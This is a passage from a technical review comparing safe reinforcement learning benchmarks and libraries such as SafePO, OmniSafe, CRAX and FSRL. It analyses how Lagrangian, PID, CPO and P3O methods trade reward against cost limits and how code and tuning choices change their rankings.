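The methods differ little in safety on the velocity tasks. Of the 48 results (eight methods on six bodies), 44 are within the cost limit, compared with 73 of 160 in navigation. Averaged over the six bodies, every method's cost was within the limit, as Ji and colleagues write, but TRPO-Lag's cost on Humanoid was 2.38 times the limit. Compared with unconstrained PPO, PPO-Lag cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

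CPPO-PID has three of the six best results, CUP has two, TRPO-Lag has one, and PPO-Lag and CPO have none. But CPPO-PID has the lowest average return in navigation, so a paper could make it look like the best or the worst Lagrangian method by choosing which group of tasks to report.

Ji and colleagues call the differences in reward on these tasks negligible. This is fair for Humanoid, where every method's return was between 0.64 and 0.73, and for Ant, where only PCPO fell well behind, but not for Swimmer, where CPPO-PID had a return of 0.91 and FOCOPS 0.47.

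The multi-agent versions of PPO-Lag and CPO differed more in safety. Ji and colleagues ran them on eight velocity tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. The Lagrangian version met the limit on seven tasks and the CPO version on four.

### Oscillation during training

Ji and colleagues also sorted the costs recorded during training into bands, from "strongly unsafe" to "strongly safe". PPO-Lag's costs fell in the two extreme bands more often than CPO's, which stayed closer to the limit. CPPO-PID earned about as much reward during training as PPO-Lag but was strongly unsafe less often, as its designers intended.

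OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which plots the episode costs of several methods on four tasks with five seeds each, reports a similar result. PPO-Lag's costs swung widely, while the PID version had much smaller extremes. The page attributes this to the known difficulty of setting the Lagrange multiplier.

PPO-Lag finished within the limit on 14 navigation tasks and CPPO-PID on only nine, which seems to conflict with these findings. But a final score measures a method only at the end of training. If a method held its true average cost at exactly the limit of 25, noise in the evaluation episodes would put the measured cost above 25 about half the time. A method that often pushes its cost below the limit is more likely to pass, but it earns less reward.

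Noise can't explain most of CPPO-PID's failures, however, because the cost was at least 1.79 times the limit in eight of the 11. SafePO's settings may be the cause. They set the proportional gain to 0.1, so a cost reading of 50 adds 2.5 to λ at once, whereas PPO-Lag's multiplier typically moves by about 0.035 per update. In random layouts, where costs vary widely between episodes, a gain this high could make λ jump around. Ji and colleagues themselves warn that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate.

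### OmniSafe's tables

OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, covers 16 constrained methods, including all eight from the SafePO comparison. Each run lasted 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and the published script uses five seeds. The navigation results are for Goal and Button only, at both levels, with the Point and Car robots.

This table averages reward and cost over those eight tasks. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward between 17 and 34 on each, so no single task dominates the averages.

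| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 0 | 25.8 | 184 |
| PPO-Lag | 3 | 4.6 | 33 |
| TRPO-Lag | 2 | 8.0 | 29 |
| CPPO-PID | 2 | 2.2 | 30 |
| TRPO-PID | 4 | 6.5 | 24 |
| RCPO | 2 | 5.7 | 33 |
| CPO | 0 | 7.8 | 40 |
| PCPO | 1 | 5.9 | 43 |
| CUP | 1 | 4.1 | 79 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 5.5 | 34 |
| P3O | 0 | −0.1 | 50 |
| TRPO with early termination | 8 | 10.2 | 24 |

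In OmniSafe's navigation table, TRPO-Lag looks better than CPO, with about the same reward and a lower cost on seven of the eight tasks. TRPO-Lag also had the lower cost in SafePO's results on all four first-level tasks that both comparisons include. But CPO's three best results in the SafePO comparison were on Goal with Doggo and on Circle and Push with Racecar, none of which happen to be in OmniSafe's table.

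TRPO-PID, which SafePO's comparison doesn't include, may be the best of the multiplier methods here. Its average cost was under 25, and it earned three times as much reward as CPPO-PID, the version built on PPO. This is another sign that the base algorithm can matter as much as the penalty rule.

The early termination methods, in the last row of the table, have the best results on seven of the eight tasks, six with TRPO and one with PPO. They end the episode once the agent has used up its cost allowance, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. This rule also guarantees the safety score, which is why, as Ji and colleagues explain in the OmniSafe paper, many of the costs for these methods are exactly 25.00. The result is impressive if a real robot could stop safely at any moment, but we can learn little from it about a car on a motorway, where stopping suddenly may be the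 most dangerous thing to do.

On the velocity tasks, OmniSafe's results resemble SafePO's. The eight shared methods met the limit in 45 of 48 cases.

### How far OmniSafe confirms SafePO

Eight methods and four navigation tasks appear in both the SafePO and OmniSafe comparisons. The two sets of results agree on whether the method met the cost limit in 26 of the 32 cases. PPO-Lag accounts for two of the six disagreements. Its cost on Button with Car was 12 in SafePO and 56 in OmniSafe, and its cost on Button with Point was 33 in SafePO and 21 in OmniSafe.

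The spread in OmniSafe's results makes differences this large unsurprising. On the first level of Goal with Point, PPO-Lag's cost was 25.8 with a standard deviation of 35. That fails the strict rule, but a set of evaluation episodes with slightly lower costs would have passed. TRPO-Lag's cost on the same task was 23.0 with a standard deviation of 8.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same group produced both sets of results and some of the numbers overlap. For all six velocity tasks, the normalised cost that the Safety-Gymnasium paper gives for PPO is exactly OmniSafe's PPO cost divided by 25, while the paper's own table of raw scores lists slightly different costs. TRPO-Lag's cost on Humanoid is 59.85 in one comparison and 59.56 in the other, although OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 117. Separate training runs would rarely match so closely. The two sets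 of results may share some trained agents, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of the same ranking.

### CRAX

In *CRAX*, the Eindhoven group (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this kind of benchmark to run entirely on a graphics processor. They report peak simulation speeds 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics card, and they estimate it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

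They used the extra speed for longer training and more repetition. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as in the SafePO and OmniSafe comparisons, and each result averages ten seeds, a number they chose after measuring how confidence intervals narrow as seeds are added. There are eight tasks with three levels of difficulty each:

- The Point robot does Goal, Circle and Push, as in the older suites but with harder layouts.
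- A humanoid runs under a speed limit, and in a separate task moves forward under a low ceiling.
- A six-legged spider walks while keeping certain feet off the ground.
- A two-legged walker steps over hazards on a path.
- A robot arm reaches for a target without touching hazards.

The cost limit is 25 per episode throughout, but episodes last from 200 steps in the arm task to 2,000 in the Push, walker and speed-limit tasks. Some tasks also use graded costs instead of 0 and 1. The same limit is therefore much stricter on some tasks than on others. Even unconstrained PPO met it on three of the 24 combinations of task and level.

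To check the new CRAX simulator, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag on the ant velocity task there and in Safety-Gymnasium, using OmniSafe's code for the latter. In both, PPO-Lag reached a reward of about 3,000, with costs that oscillated around 25. It took about half as many steps in CRAX and overshot the cost limit less. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the other inherited tasks harder, so scores on those tasks are not comparable with older ones.

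The main comparison covers PPO and seven constrained methods. Four of the seven are the familiar PPO-Lag, a PID version of it, P3O and FOCOPS. CRPO has no multiplier and instead improves reward when cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. PPO-Cost subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1. Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO, PCPO or TRPO-Lag, so CRAX provides no evidence on the dispute over CPO versus Lagrangian methods.

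In the table below, a method wins a task if it has the highest reward among methods with a cost under 25. The last column compares PPO-Lag with each other method under Safety Gym's ranking rule, using the scores that Tomilin and colleagues report for each task. The two numbers sometimes add up to less than 24 because the methods tied or both broke the cost limit on some tasks.

| Method | Wins (of 24) | Within the limit | PPO-Lag ranks higher / lower |
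|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 9 / 14 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 14 / 8 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 18 / 5 |
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 96% | – |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 21 / 2 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 16 / 7 |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% | 19 / 5 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 17 / 6 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates, that P3O and FOCOPS are the strongest, and that PPO-Lag is the safest but fails to reach high rewards. The first conclusion is clearly right. The claim that P3O and FOCOPS are strongest depends on counting wins, which ignores how badly a method does on the tasks it doesn't win. FOCOPS, for example, was excellent on Goal, Push and the robot arm, but its humanoid scored 228 under the easiest speed limit, where PPO-Lag's scored 2,443, and its spider barely moved. PPO-Lag ranks above FOCOPS on 14 tasks and below it on eight.

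P3O is the only method that ranks above PPO-Lag more often than below it. PPO-Lag ranks above P3O in nine results, but four of those depend on P3O narrowly exceeding the cost limit, with costs between 25.6 and 27.5. On Push at the first level, P3O earned a reward of 47.7 at a cost of 26.7, and PPO-Lag earned 26.6 at a cost of 17.6. Many users would prefer P3O's agent there. However, P3O won on the spider's hardest level with a reward of 0.1, when every other method within the limit earned 0.0.

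The wins on Point Goal also call for some caution. At the first level, PPO, P3O and FOCOPS earned rewards of 34 to 37. At the second, PPO earned 30, while P3O earned 64 and FOCOPS 73, both within the cost limit. This is strange, because PPO can ignore hazards and the other two have to avoid them. PPO may have learned the harder task badly, or the runs may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe. Only two of the 14 wins for P3O and FOCOPS come from these results, so the ranking doesn't depend on them.

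Tomilin and colleagues also measured safety during training, on the first level. P3O learned fastest on average but had the most excess cost on every task except Circle. The PID version had less excess cost than PPO-Lag on every task where either method exceeded the cost limit. This is a more independent confirmation of the Peking group's finding on oscillation, because different researchers used their own code. As in the SafePO navigation results, steadier training did not lead to better final scores. PPO-Lag ranks above the PID version on 16 of the 24 tasks.

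### How these results can all be true

The largest conflict concerns P3O, which finished last in OmniSafe's navigation results and first in CRAX. The two implementations are probably different algorithms in practice. The original P3O uses a fixed penalty weight κ. In CRAX, κ starts at 0.01 and changes during training, where each increase multiplies it by 1.1 and each decrease by 0.9. The penalty is therefore negligible at first, and κ needs 49 increases in a row to pass 1, which gives the agent time to learn the task first. A fixed κ that was too high could explain why OmniSafe's P3O agents earned almost no reward, but it wouldn't explain why their costs stayed at twice the limit.

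CRAX's version of P3O is also close to a Lagrangian method. Its penalty weight rises when the agent exceeds the cost limit and can fall later, much as a multiplier does. The main remaining difference is that P3O penalises only the predicted cost above the limit. Its eight wins are evidence for that form of penalty, but not against adjusting a penalty during training.

Task difficulty explains some of PPO-Lag's mixed record. On the first level of CRAX, PPO-Lag ranks above P3O on five tasks and below it on two. On the two harder levels combined, it ranks above P3O on four tasks and below it on 12. PPO-Lag still met the limit on all 16 of these harder tasks, but its reward fell sharply, for example from 34 on the first level of Point Goal to 7 on the third. SafePO's main table has only first-level tasks, which probably favors PPO-Lag. However, the harder levels of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium differ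 too much for the CRAX results to show how PPO-Lag would compare with an adaptive P3O on Safety-Gymnasium.

The number of Lagrangian methods in each comparison also matters, because a family with more entrants has more chances to produce the best result on any given task. Four of the eight methods in SafePO's comparison are Lagrangian, as are two of the seven constrained methods in CRAX. As a group, the Lagrangian methods had the best result on 14 of 20 SafePO navigation tasks and three of 24 CRAX tasks. The difference is much smaller for PPO-Lag alone, which had the best result on four of the SafePO tasks and two of the CRAX tasks.

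CRAX's main comparison also includes only first-order constrained methods, so it leaves out the second-order group that earned the most reward in SafePO's navigation results. The base algorithm can make a large difference too. In a side experiment, Tomilin and colleagues attached the same kind of multiplier to SAC, which reuses stored experience, and ran it on four first-level tasks. It met the limit on all four. On the humanoid's low-ceiling task it earned 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lag, but PPO-Lag did better on Point Goal and on the ant's velocity task. Lowering PPO's clipping range alone was enough for PPO-Lag to overtake FOCOPS on Point Push.

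## Whether the ranking survives a change of code

Implementations of PPO-Lag and CPO differ between libraries. A gap between the two algorithms in a benchmark may therefore come from the algorithms themselves, the code or the settings that came with it. The Safety-Gymnasium paper has the most direct evidence on this, because Ji and colleagues ran the same algorithms from several codebases on the same ten tasks.

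### One task in four codebases

The Safety-Gymnasium paper compared SafePO with OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, the code behind the 2019 study, and with RL-Safety-Algorithms, a library by Sven Gronauer of the Technical University of Munich. For FOCOPS, it used the original implementation. The ten tasks were the first levels of Goal and Button with the Point and Car robots, plus the six velocity tasks, all with a cost limit of 25.

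On Goal with the Point robot, the results were as follows (normalised return, then normalised cost):

| Method | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 | – |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.33 / 0.72 | – |
| PPO-Lag | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.66 / 0.77 | – | – |
| FOCOPS | 0.56 / 1.32 | – | – | 0.81 / 1.53 |

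CPO was 10% over the limit in SafePO and 99% over it in OpenAI's code, with about the same reward in both. In RL-Safety-Algorithms, CPO was as far over the limit as in OpenAI's code but earned about a third of the reward. PPO-Lag was 50% over the limit in SafePO but within it in OpenAI's code, where it also earned more reward.

A researcher who used only SafePO would find that CPO beat PPO-Lag on both reward and cost. One who used only OpenAI's code would find that PPO-Lag was the safe method and that CPO had twice the permitted cost. Chance may explain some of this, since PPO-Lag's cost differed by 18 between the two libraries and OmniSafe's runs of PPO-Lag on this task had a standard deviation of 35.

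### Library against algorithm on all ten tasks

The next table averages each version's results over the four navigation tasks and the six velocity tasks.

| Method and code | Navigation: return / cost | Within limit (of 4) | Velocity: return / cost | Within limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, SafePO | 0.44 / 1.52 | 0 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 6 |
| CPO, Safety Starter Agents | 0.70 / 2.79 | 0 | 0.31 / 1.02 | 3 |
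| CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.18 / 2.46 | 0 | 0.30 / 0.84 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag, SafePO | 0.44 / 1.09 | 1 | 0.57 / 0.98 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lag, Safety Starter Agents | 0.40 / 0.92 | 3 | 0.32 / 0.84 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lag, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.26 / 0.78 | 4 | 0.46 / 0.85 | 4 |
| PPO-Lag, SafePO | 0.28 / 0.92 | 2 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 5 |
| PPO-Lag, Safety Starter Agents | 0.34 / 0.73 | 4 | 0.30 / 0.80 | 4 |
| FOCOPS, SafePO | 0.34 / 1.25 | 1 | 0.55 / 0.66 | 5 |
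| FOCOPS, original code | 0.71 / 3.44 | 0 | 0.60 / 0.47 | 6 |

SafePO and OpenAI's library both have CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, so it is possible to compare the effect of changing the library with the effect of changing the algorithm. These are the average differences between two scores on the same task:

| What changes | Navigation return | Navigation cost | Velocity return | Velocity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
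| Only the library | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Only the algorithm | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

On the velocity tasks, the choice of library affected reward about six times as much as the choice of algorithm. The difference between libraries was most extreme on Humanoid, where all three algorithms had returns of 0.71 or 0.72 in SafePO and between 0.05 and 0.07 in OpenAI's code. A paper that compared a new method in SafePO with a PPO-Lag baseline in OpenAI's code could report a tenfold improvement that came entirely from the change of library.

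In navigation, the algorithm mattered more, mainly because CPO's costs were so high in OpenAI's code. TRPO-Lag had a lower cost than CPO on all four navigation tasks in all three libraries, and CPO exceeded the limit every time. The size of the gap depended on the library. TRPO-Lag's average navigation cost was lower than CPO's by 1.87 times the limit in OpenAI's code, but by only 0.43 times the limit in SafePO.

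Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, TRPO-Lag in OpenAI's code beats CPO on six of the ten tasks and loses on one. It wins seven and loses three in RL-Safety-Algorithms, and wins four and loses three in SafePO. CPO's disadvantage is therefore probably not just due to a fault in OpenAI's code, but SafePO's results alone give little reason to prefer TRPO-Lag.

The three libraries are not fully independent and could share a mistake, because Ji and colleagues checked SafePO line by line against established open-source code where it existed. If the core of each algorithm is the same in all three libraries, the differences must come from settings or surrounding code, such as the scaling of inputs. The comparison can't separate these causes because it lists settings only for SafePO.

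Checking against published results doesn't settle the matter either, because those results can conflict. The OmniSafe paper reports that the library's algorithms were tested for consistency with the original papers. For CPO, however, the 2017 paper found costs close to the limit, and the 2019 study found costs far above it.

### A summary score that rewards caution

Ji and colleagues summarise each version by dividing its average return by its average cost over the ten tasks. SafePO has the highest ratio for all four algorithms:

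| Method | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 | – |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | – |
| PPO-Lag | 0.64 | 0.41 | – | – |
| FOCOPS | 0.52 | – | – | 0.39 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the other implementations, but the ratio of return to cost is a poor basis for that conclusion. An agent with a return of 0.50 and a cost exactly at the limit scores 0.50, while one with a return of 0.10 and a cost of 0.10 scores 1.00. The second agent has given up most of its reward to reduce its cost further than the limit requires. In their notes to the table, they treat a lower cost as better only when it is above the limit, but the ratio keeps rising as cost falls towards zero.

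The ratio also hides violations by averaging them with low costs on other tasks. SafePO's TRPO-Lag has the best ratio of the three versions but meets the cost limit on only five tasks, compared with seven for OpenAI's version and eight for Gronauer's. If the highest return within the limit decides the winner instead, OpenAI's PPO-Lag beats SafePO's on all four navigation tasks, while SafePO's wins on four of the six velocity tasks.

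The distortion is reversed for FOCOPS. The original code beats SafePO's version on four of the six velocity tasks, but its cost on Button with Car is six times the limit, which lowers its ratio. SafePO's FOCOPS results are also slightly inconsistent. Their normalised cost on Walker2d is 0.68 in this comparison but 0.16 in the paper's main results. Using the lower figure would raise SafePO's ratio from 0.52 to about 0.56.

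### Bullet-Safety-Gym

CPO looks much safer in results from Gronauer (2022), who created RL-Safety-Algorithms. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* used that library to test four constrained methods on a suite built on a different physics simulator, PyBullet. Four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) each perform four tasks. Circle and Gather follow the tasks in the first CPO experiments, Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal, and Run rewards moving quickly between two boundaries under a speed limit.

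Every constrained method received the same amount of tuning. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings per method on each task, with four seeds each, and reported the one with the highest return within the cost limit, or the one with the smallest violation if none met the limit. Choosing the best of nine makes all the methods look better.

The table gives average return as a share of unconstrained TRPO's, followed by the number of tasks within the limit.

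| Task group | TRPO-Lag | CPO | PDO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 / 4 | 0.46 / 4 | 0.76 / 3 | 0.52 / 4 |
| Gather | 0.51 / 2 | 0.44 / 4 | 0.45 / 4 | 0.43 / 4 |
| Reach | 0.28 / 4 | 0.19 / 3 | 0.25 / 4 | 0.10 / 3 |
| Run | 0.32 / 3 | 0.32 / 2 | 0.28 / 1 | 0.30 / 3 |

Gronauer concludes that TRPO-Lag did best on ten of the 16 tasks, although two of those are ties in the rounded scores. Compared with CPO, it won ten tasks, lost five and tied one. But both met the cost limit on 13 tasks, and CPO's worst violation was smaller (21% over the limit, against 60% for TRPO-Lag). CPO's weakness in this comparison was low reward, whereas on Safety Gym it was high cost.

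In Ji and colleagues' runs, by contrast, CPO from the same library exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks. Gronauer used different tasks and tuned CPO separately for each one. Gronauer also reduced the random noise in the agent's actions to zero during training, and evaluated the final policy without noise. According to Gronauer, this reduction was crucial for meeting the limit. With it, CPO could comply without the failure predictor that its designers had used in 2017. The lack of such a reduction is a plausible explanation for part of CPO's failure in 2019, but Gronauer gives no scores for CPO with constant noise on the same tasks.

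PDO and TRPO-Lag are usually two names for one algorithm, but Gronauer's library implements them separately. PDO updates its multiplier with Adam and has no line search, while TRPO-Lag uses plain gradient descent and a line search. On Run with the ball, car and drone, PDO's costs were 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 times for TRPO-Lag. In these tasks, the agent can exceed the limit after only a few updates. PDO and TRPO-Lag differed more in safety than TRPO-Lag and CPO did.

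### FSRL's claim about CPO

FSRL's developers are the most explicit in blaming CPO's poor reputation on its code. They note in their documentation that CPO failed to satisfy its constraints in the Safety Gym results, and that later papers using the same code may have repeated the failure. They write that CPO "can achieve good safety performance in most tasks" with suitable settings and a better implementation.

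They do not support this with published scores. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the paper that goes with the library, repeats the claim and strengthens "good" to "superior". But its result tables cover only offline methods, which learn from stored data without acting in the environment. Liu, Guo and colleagues generated that data with FSRL's agents, varying the cost limit and keeping exploration noise high to make it diverse, so it can't serve as a clean test of CPO's compliance.

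SafePO's results partly support the claim. Its CPO met the cost limit on all six velocity tasks, and its navigation costs were far lower than those of OpenAI's version. It still exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, so better code and settings reduced the problem there but did not solve it.

FSRL's source code suggests another reason why its CPO might comply more often. By default, it standardises the cost advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, but it leaves the violation, c = C − d, in its original units. The mismatch matters because CPO switches to its recovery step when c exceeds √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b).

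Once the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 1, bᵀH⁻¹b can't be much above 1 (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). With FSRL's default δ of 0.01, that threshold is at most about √0.02, or 0.14. At a limit of 25, the algorithm weighs reward against cost only when the average cost is between roughly 24.86 and 25.14. It only reduces cost when the average is above that range, and takes an ordinary TRPO step when the average is below it.

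In effect, this switches between two objectives, much like CRPO in the CRAX comparison. It should bring an unsafe policy back to the limit more forcefully than the original paper's CPO does, probably with some loss of reward. If FSRL's CPO is safer, part of the reason may be that it is a different algorithm from the original.

The line search also differs from the usual one. FSRL rescales CPO's step to length 1, then tries up to ten progressively shorter steps. If all ten fail its tests, the code keeps the policy from the last one instead of restoring the old policy. An update can therefore leave the trust region or raise the estimated cost, which the line search is meant to prevent.

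### FSRL's Lagrangian baselines

FSRL's PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are PID-Lagrangian methods by default, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the plain versions in SafePO. FSRL's default gains are 0.05 for the proportional term, 0.0005 for the integral term and 0.1 for the derivative term. λ starts at zero, and the previous violation also counts as zero in the first update. If the first measured cost is 50 and the limit is 25, the calculation in FSRL's code gives:

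λ = 0.05 × 25 + 0.0005 × 25 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.76

Cost then has 79% of the weight in FSRL's combined objective, compared with about 3% in SafePO's after the same reading. If the cost stays at 50, FSRL's λ drops to 1.28 at the next update because the derivative term is then zero.

The developers describe these defaults as well tuned for many tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. FSRL's project page also describes an option that loads separate defaults for a given task. Separate defaults are sensible because Gronauer found that no single configuration kept costs within the limit on every task. But two papers that both report using "FSRL defaults" may have used different settings.

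FSRL's developers also say that Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG, two standard algorithms that reuse old experience, may perform poorly if they update the multiplier from that old experience too. FSRL updates it from the agent's latest episodes instead, which the developers report works well.

### Which code details could explain the gaps

Several other differences could change a ranking, but the developers have tested only a few of them separately.

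| Detail | How the code differs | What the developers report |
|---|---|---|
| Observation scaling | SafePO normalises observations; Safety Starter Agents does not | Consistently better results with normalisation in SafePO |
| Reward scaling | Optional in SafePO; off by default in FSRL | Mixed results in SafePO, especially on Hopper and Walker2d |
| Multiplier optimiser | Adam in SafePO; plain gradient descent in Gronauer's TRPO-Lag; PID in FSRL | Adam increased oscillation in Gronauer's TRPO-Lag but reduced violations in PDO |
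| Exploration noise | Gronauer reduces it to zero during training | Crucial for meeting the limit, according to Gronauer |
| Advantage normalisation | FSRL standardises reward and cost advantages separately | No separate test |
| Cost critic | FSRL's CPO trains it for 20 iterations per update; Gronauer's library uses 80 | No separate test |
| Early stopping | FSRL's PPO-Lag stops updating once the policy change exceeds 1.5 times its target | No separate test |
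| Network size | SafePO uses two layers of 64 units, or of 256 for Ant and Doggo in navigation; Gronauer uses 64 throughout | No separate test |

The cost critic is the network that predicts future cost, and the algorithms use its predictions to calculate cost advantages. A badly trained critic can lead to bad updates in both CPO and a Lagrangian method, but it may affect CPO more because CPO relies on it to predict how much each update will change the cost.

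Observation scaling is the most likely explanation for the Humanoid gap. The robot's sensors produce many readings on very different scales, which makes learning harder for a network that receives them raw. SafePO's developers found that normalising observations consistently helped, although they give no figures. According to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* page, OpenAI's library left out normalisation because it was meant to compare its own algorithms in a straightforward way, not to make them learn as fast as possible. That choice is reasonable for comparisons within the library, where every method lacks normalisation, but it makes the library a weak source of baselines for a method trained elsewhere.

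SafePO's developers chose Adam to make λ change smoothly, but Gronauer saw stronger oscillations when TRPO-Lag used it. Both could be right, because which optimiser changes λ more smoothly depends on the learning rates and the size of the violations.

Advantage normalisation may matter as much as the optimiser, because it changes the effect of a given λ. When FSRL's PPO-Lag standardises both sets of advantages, a λ of 1 gives reward and cost roughly equal influence on any task. Without standardisation, the effect of the same λ depends on the scale of the rewards. A multiplier learning rate copied from one library to another can therefore be far too high or too low, even if the update rule is identical.

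## How much tuning changes a Lagrangian baseline

Researchers who introduce a new method usually tune it, but often run PPO-Lag at a library's default settings. The more PPO-Lag would have gained from the same tuning, the more this distorts the comparison. Some of its settings control the multiplier, such as the learning rate, the PID gains and the cap. Others belong to PPO itself, such as how far each update may move the policy and how much the agent explores. In the largest sweep so far, PPO's own settings affected reward much more than the multiplier's settings did, although critics of Lagrangian methods concentrate on the multiplier.

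### PID gains on Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested their PID-Lagrangian method on four Safety Gym tasks: the first level of Goal with Point (cost limit 25), the first level of Button with Car (50) and with Doggo (200), and the second level of Goal with Doggo (50). They varied the integral gain K_I, which is the plain method's multiplier learning rate, across at least three orders of magnitude. They combined each value with a proportional gain K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1 and averaged four runs. With K_P at 0 the method is plain PPO-Lag, so they searched over K_I in the same way for the baseline and the new method.

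They scored safety over the whole of training by adding up the excess cost at every update, where C_k is the average episode cost at update k:

total violation = Σ max(0, C_k − d)

The total violation penalises oscillation. If the limit is 25 and the cost alternates between 15 and 35, the average is at the limit, but the total violation grows by 10 every second update.

The proportional term lowered the total violation on all four tasks when K_I was below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term moved λ so fast that the proportional term made little difference. On the Goal task with Doggo, the new method also reached combinations of high reward and low violation that plain PPO-Lag did not reach at any K_I in the sweep, so a badly chosen learning rate can't explain that result.

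More generally, the proportional term made the method more tolerant of poor settings. Most of the swings in cost shrank to the level of noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high up to 0.1. A user could be wrong by a factor of ten and still get a usable agent. The size of these improvements is hard to judge because the paper presents nearly all of them in graphs, without giving the numbers.

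Stooke and colleagues also tested how much the scale of the rewards matters. They multiplied the rewards in the Goal task with the Point robot by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With their gradient rescaling, the three training curves were nearly identical. When they removed it, multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing every gain by 10, and λ had still not settled by the end of the run.

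Stooke and colleagues also describe their results as a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but the multiplier may be only part of the reason. They gave the agent a recurrent network (one with memory of earlier steps), normalised its observations, and set PPO's clip range to 0.1, half the default in OpenAI's library. Even with the plain multiplier, their Doggo agents earned reward, whereas the 2019 PPO-Lag Doggo agents earned none. The looser cost limits could explain much of that difference, but so could the changes to PPO.

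### Why Sauté RL found no difference

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, reached a different conclusion about PID control. Their own method, which CRAX includes as PPO-Sauté, aims to keep every episode under the limit. In a side experiment, they compared TRPO-Lag with a PID version and found no significant difference in performance "even after significant tuning efforts", though they noticed that PID made training somewhat more stable.

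The experiment used three tasks. In Reacher, a simulated arm must keep out of an unsafe region, with a cost limit of 10. The other two are simplified Goal tasks with Point and Car. The table gives the average episode cost, then the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded.

| Method | Reacher | Goal, Point | Goal, Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 18.2 / 19.4 | 16.2 / 55.1 | 19.9 / 68.0 |
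| TRPO-Lag | 6.4 / 14.9 | 19.2 / 55.1 | 16.7 / 64.1 |
| TRPO-Lag with PID | 5.7 / 10.9 | 18.2 / 59.8 | 13.7 / 83.0 |

The Goal tasks were very unlikely to show a difference between the two Lagrangian methods, because Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO (20 for Point). An agent that ignores safety then meets the constraint, so λ stays small and both methods behave much like ordinary TRPO. Consistent with this, TRPO-Lag's average cost with Point was slightly higher than TRPO's.

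TRPO exceeded the cost limit only on Reacher. On that task, the PID version had the same average reward as TRPO-Lag and a slightly lower average cost. Its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 10.9, compared with at least 14.9 for TRPO-Lag. This agrees with Stooke and colleagues more than it contradicts them, although Sootla and colleagues report that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on Reacher.

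The tasks also differ: Stooke and colleagues kept Safety Gym's random layouts and series of goals, while Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard in place and ended the episode at the first goal. A robot in the fixed layout has much less to learn, so the upward pressure on cost should change less during training, and a fast-reacting multiplier should matter less.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues searched for better TRPO-Lag settings on a double pendulum task. They varied the multiplier's learning rate, the length of the line search, the value network's learning rate and the number of steps per update. They tried three values of each, for up to 81 combinations, and none was significantly better than the default. So an untuned Lagrangian baseline can already be close to its best. But the search left out δ, the limit on policy change, which is TRPO's counterpart to PPO's clip range. On the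 Safety Gym tasks, they tuned only their own method and left TRPO-Lag and CPO at the defaults.

### ADRC-Lagrangian

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest attempt to improve the multiplier. It uses Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC), an engineering technique that estimates whatever is pushing a system off course and cancels it. They report up to 74% fewer violations than existing Lagrangian methods. The experiments use OmniSafe's plain and PID methods as baselines, and Jiaming Ji, the lead author of the OmniSafe paper, is on the team.

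The method makes two changes. It replaces the fixed limit d with a target r that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost starts at 125 and is steady, the limit is 25 and time is counted in updates, a typical setting puts the target at about 99 after 10 updates and 29 after 50. The multiplier then follows this rule, in which a dot means a rate of change:

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(C − r) + (k_d + ω)(Ċ − ṙ) + ωk_p ∫(C − r)dt − r̈

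The algorithm also sets ω itself, based on how abruptly the cost has changed so far. The user chooses the constants k_p and k_d.

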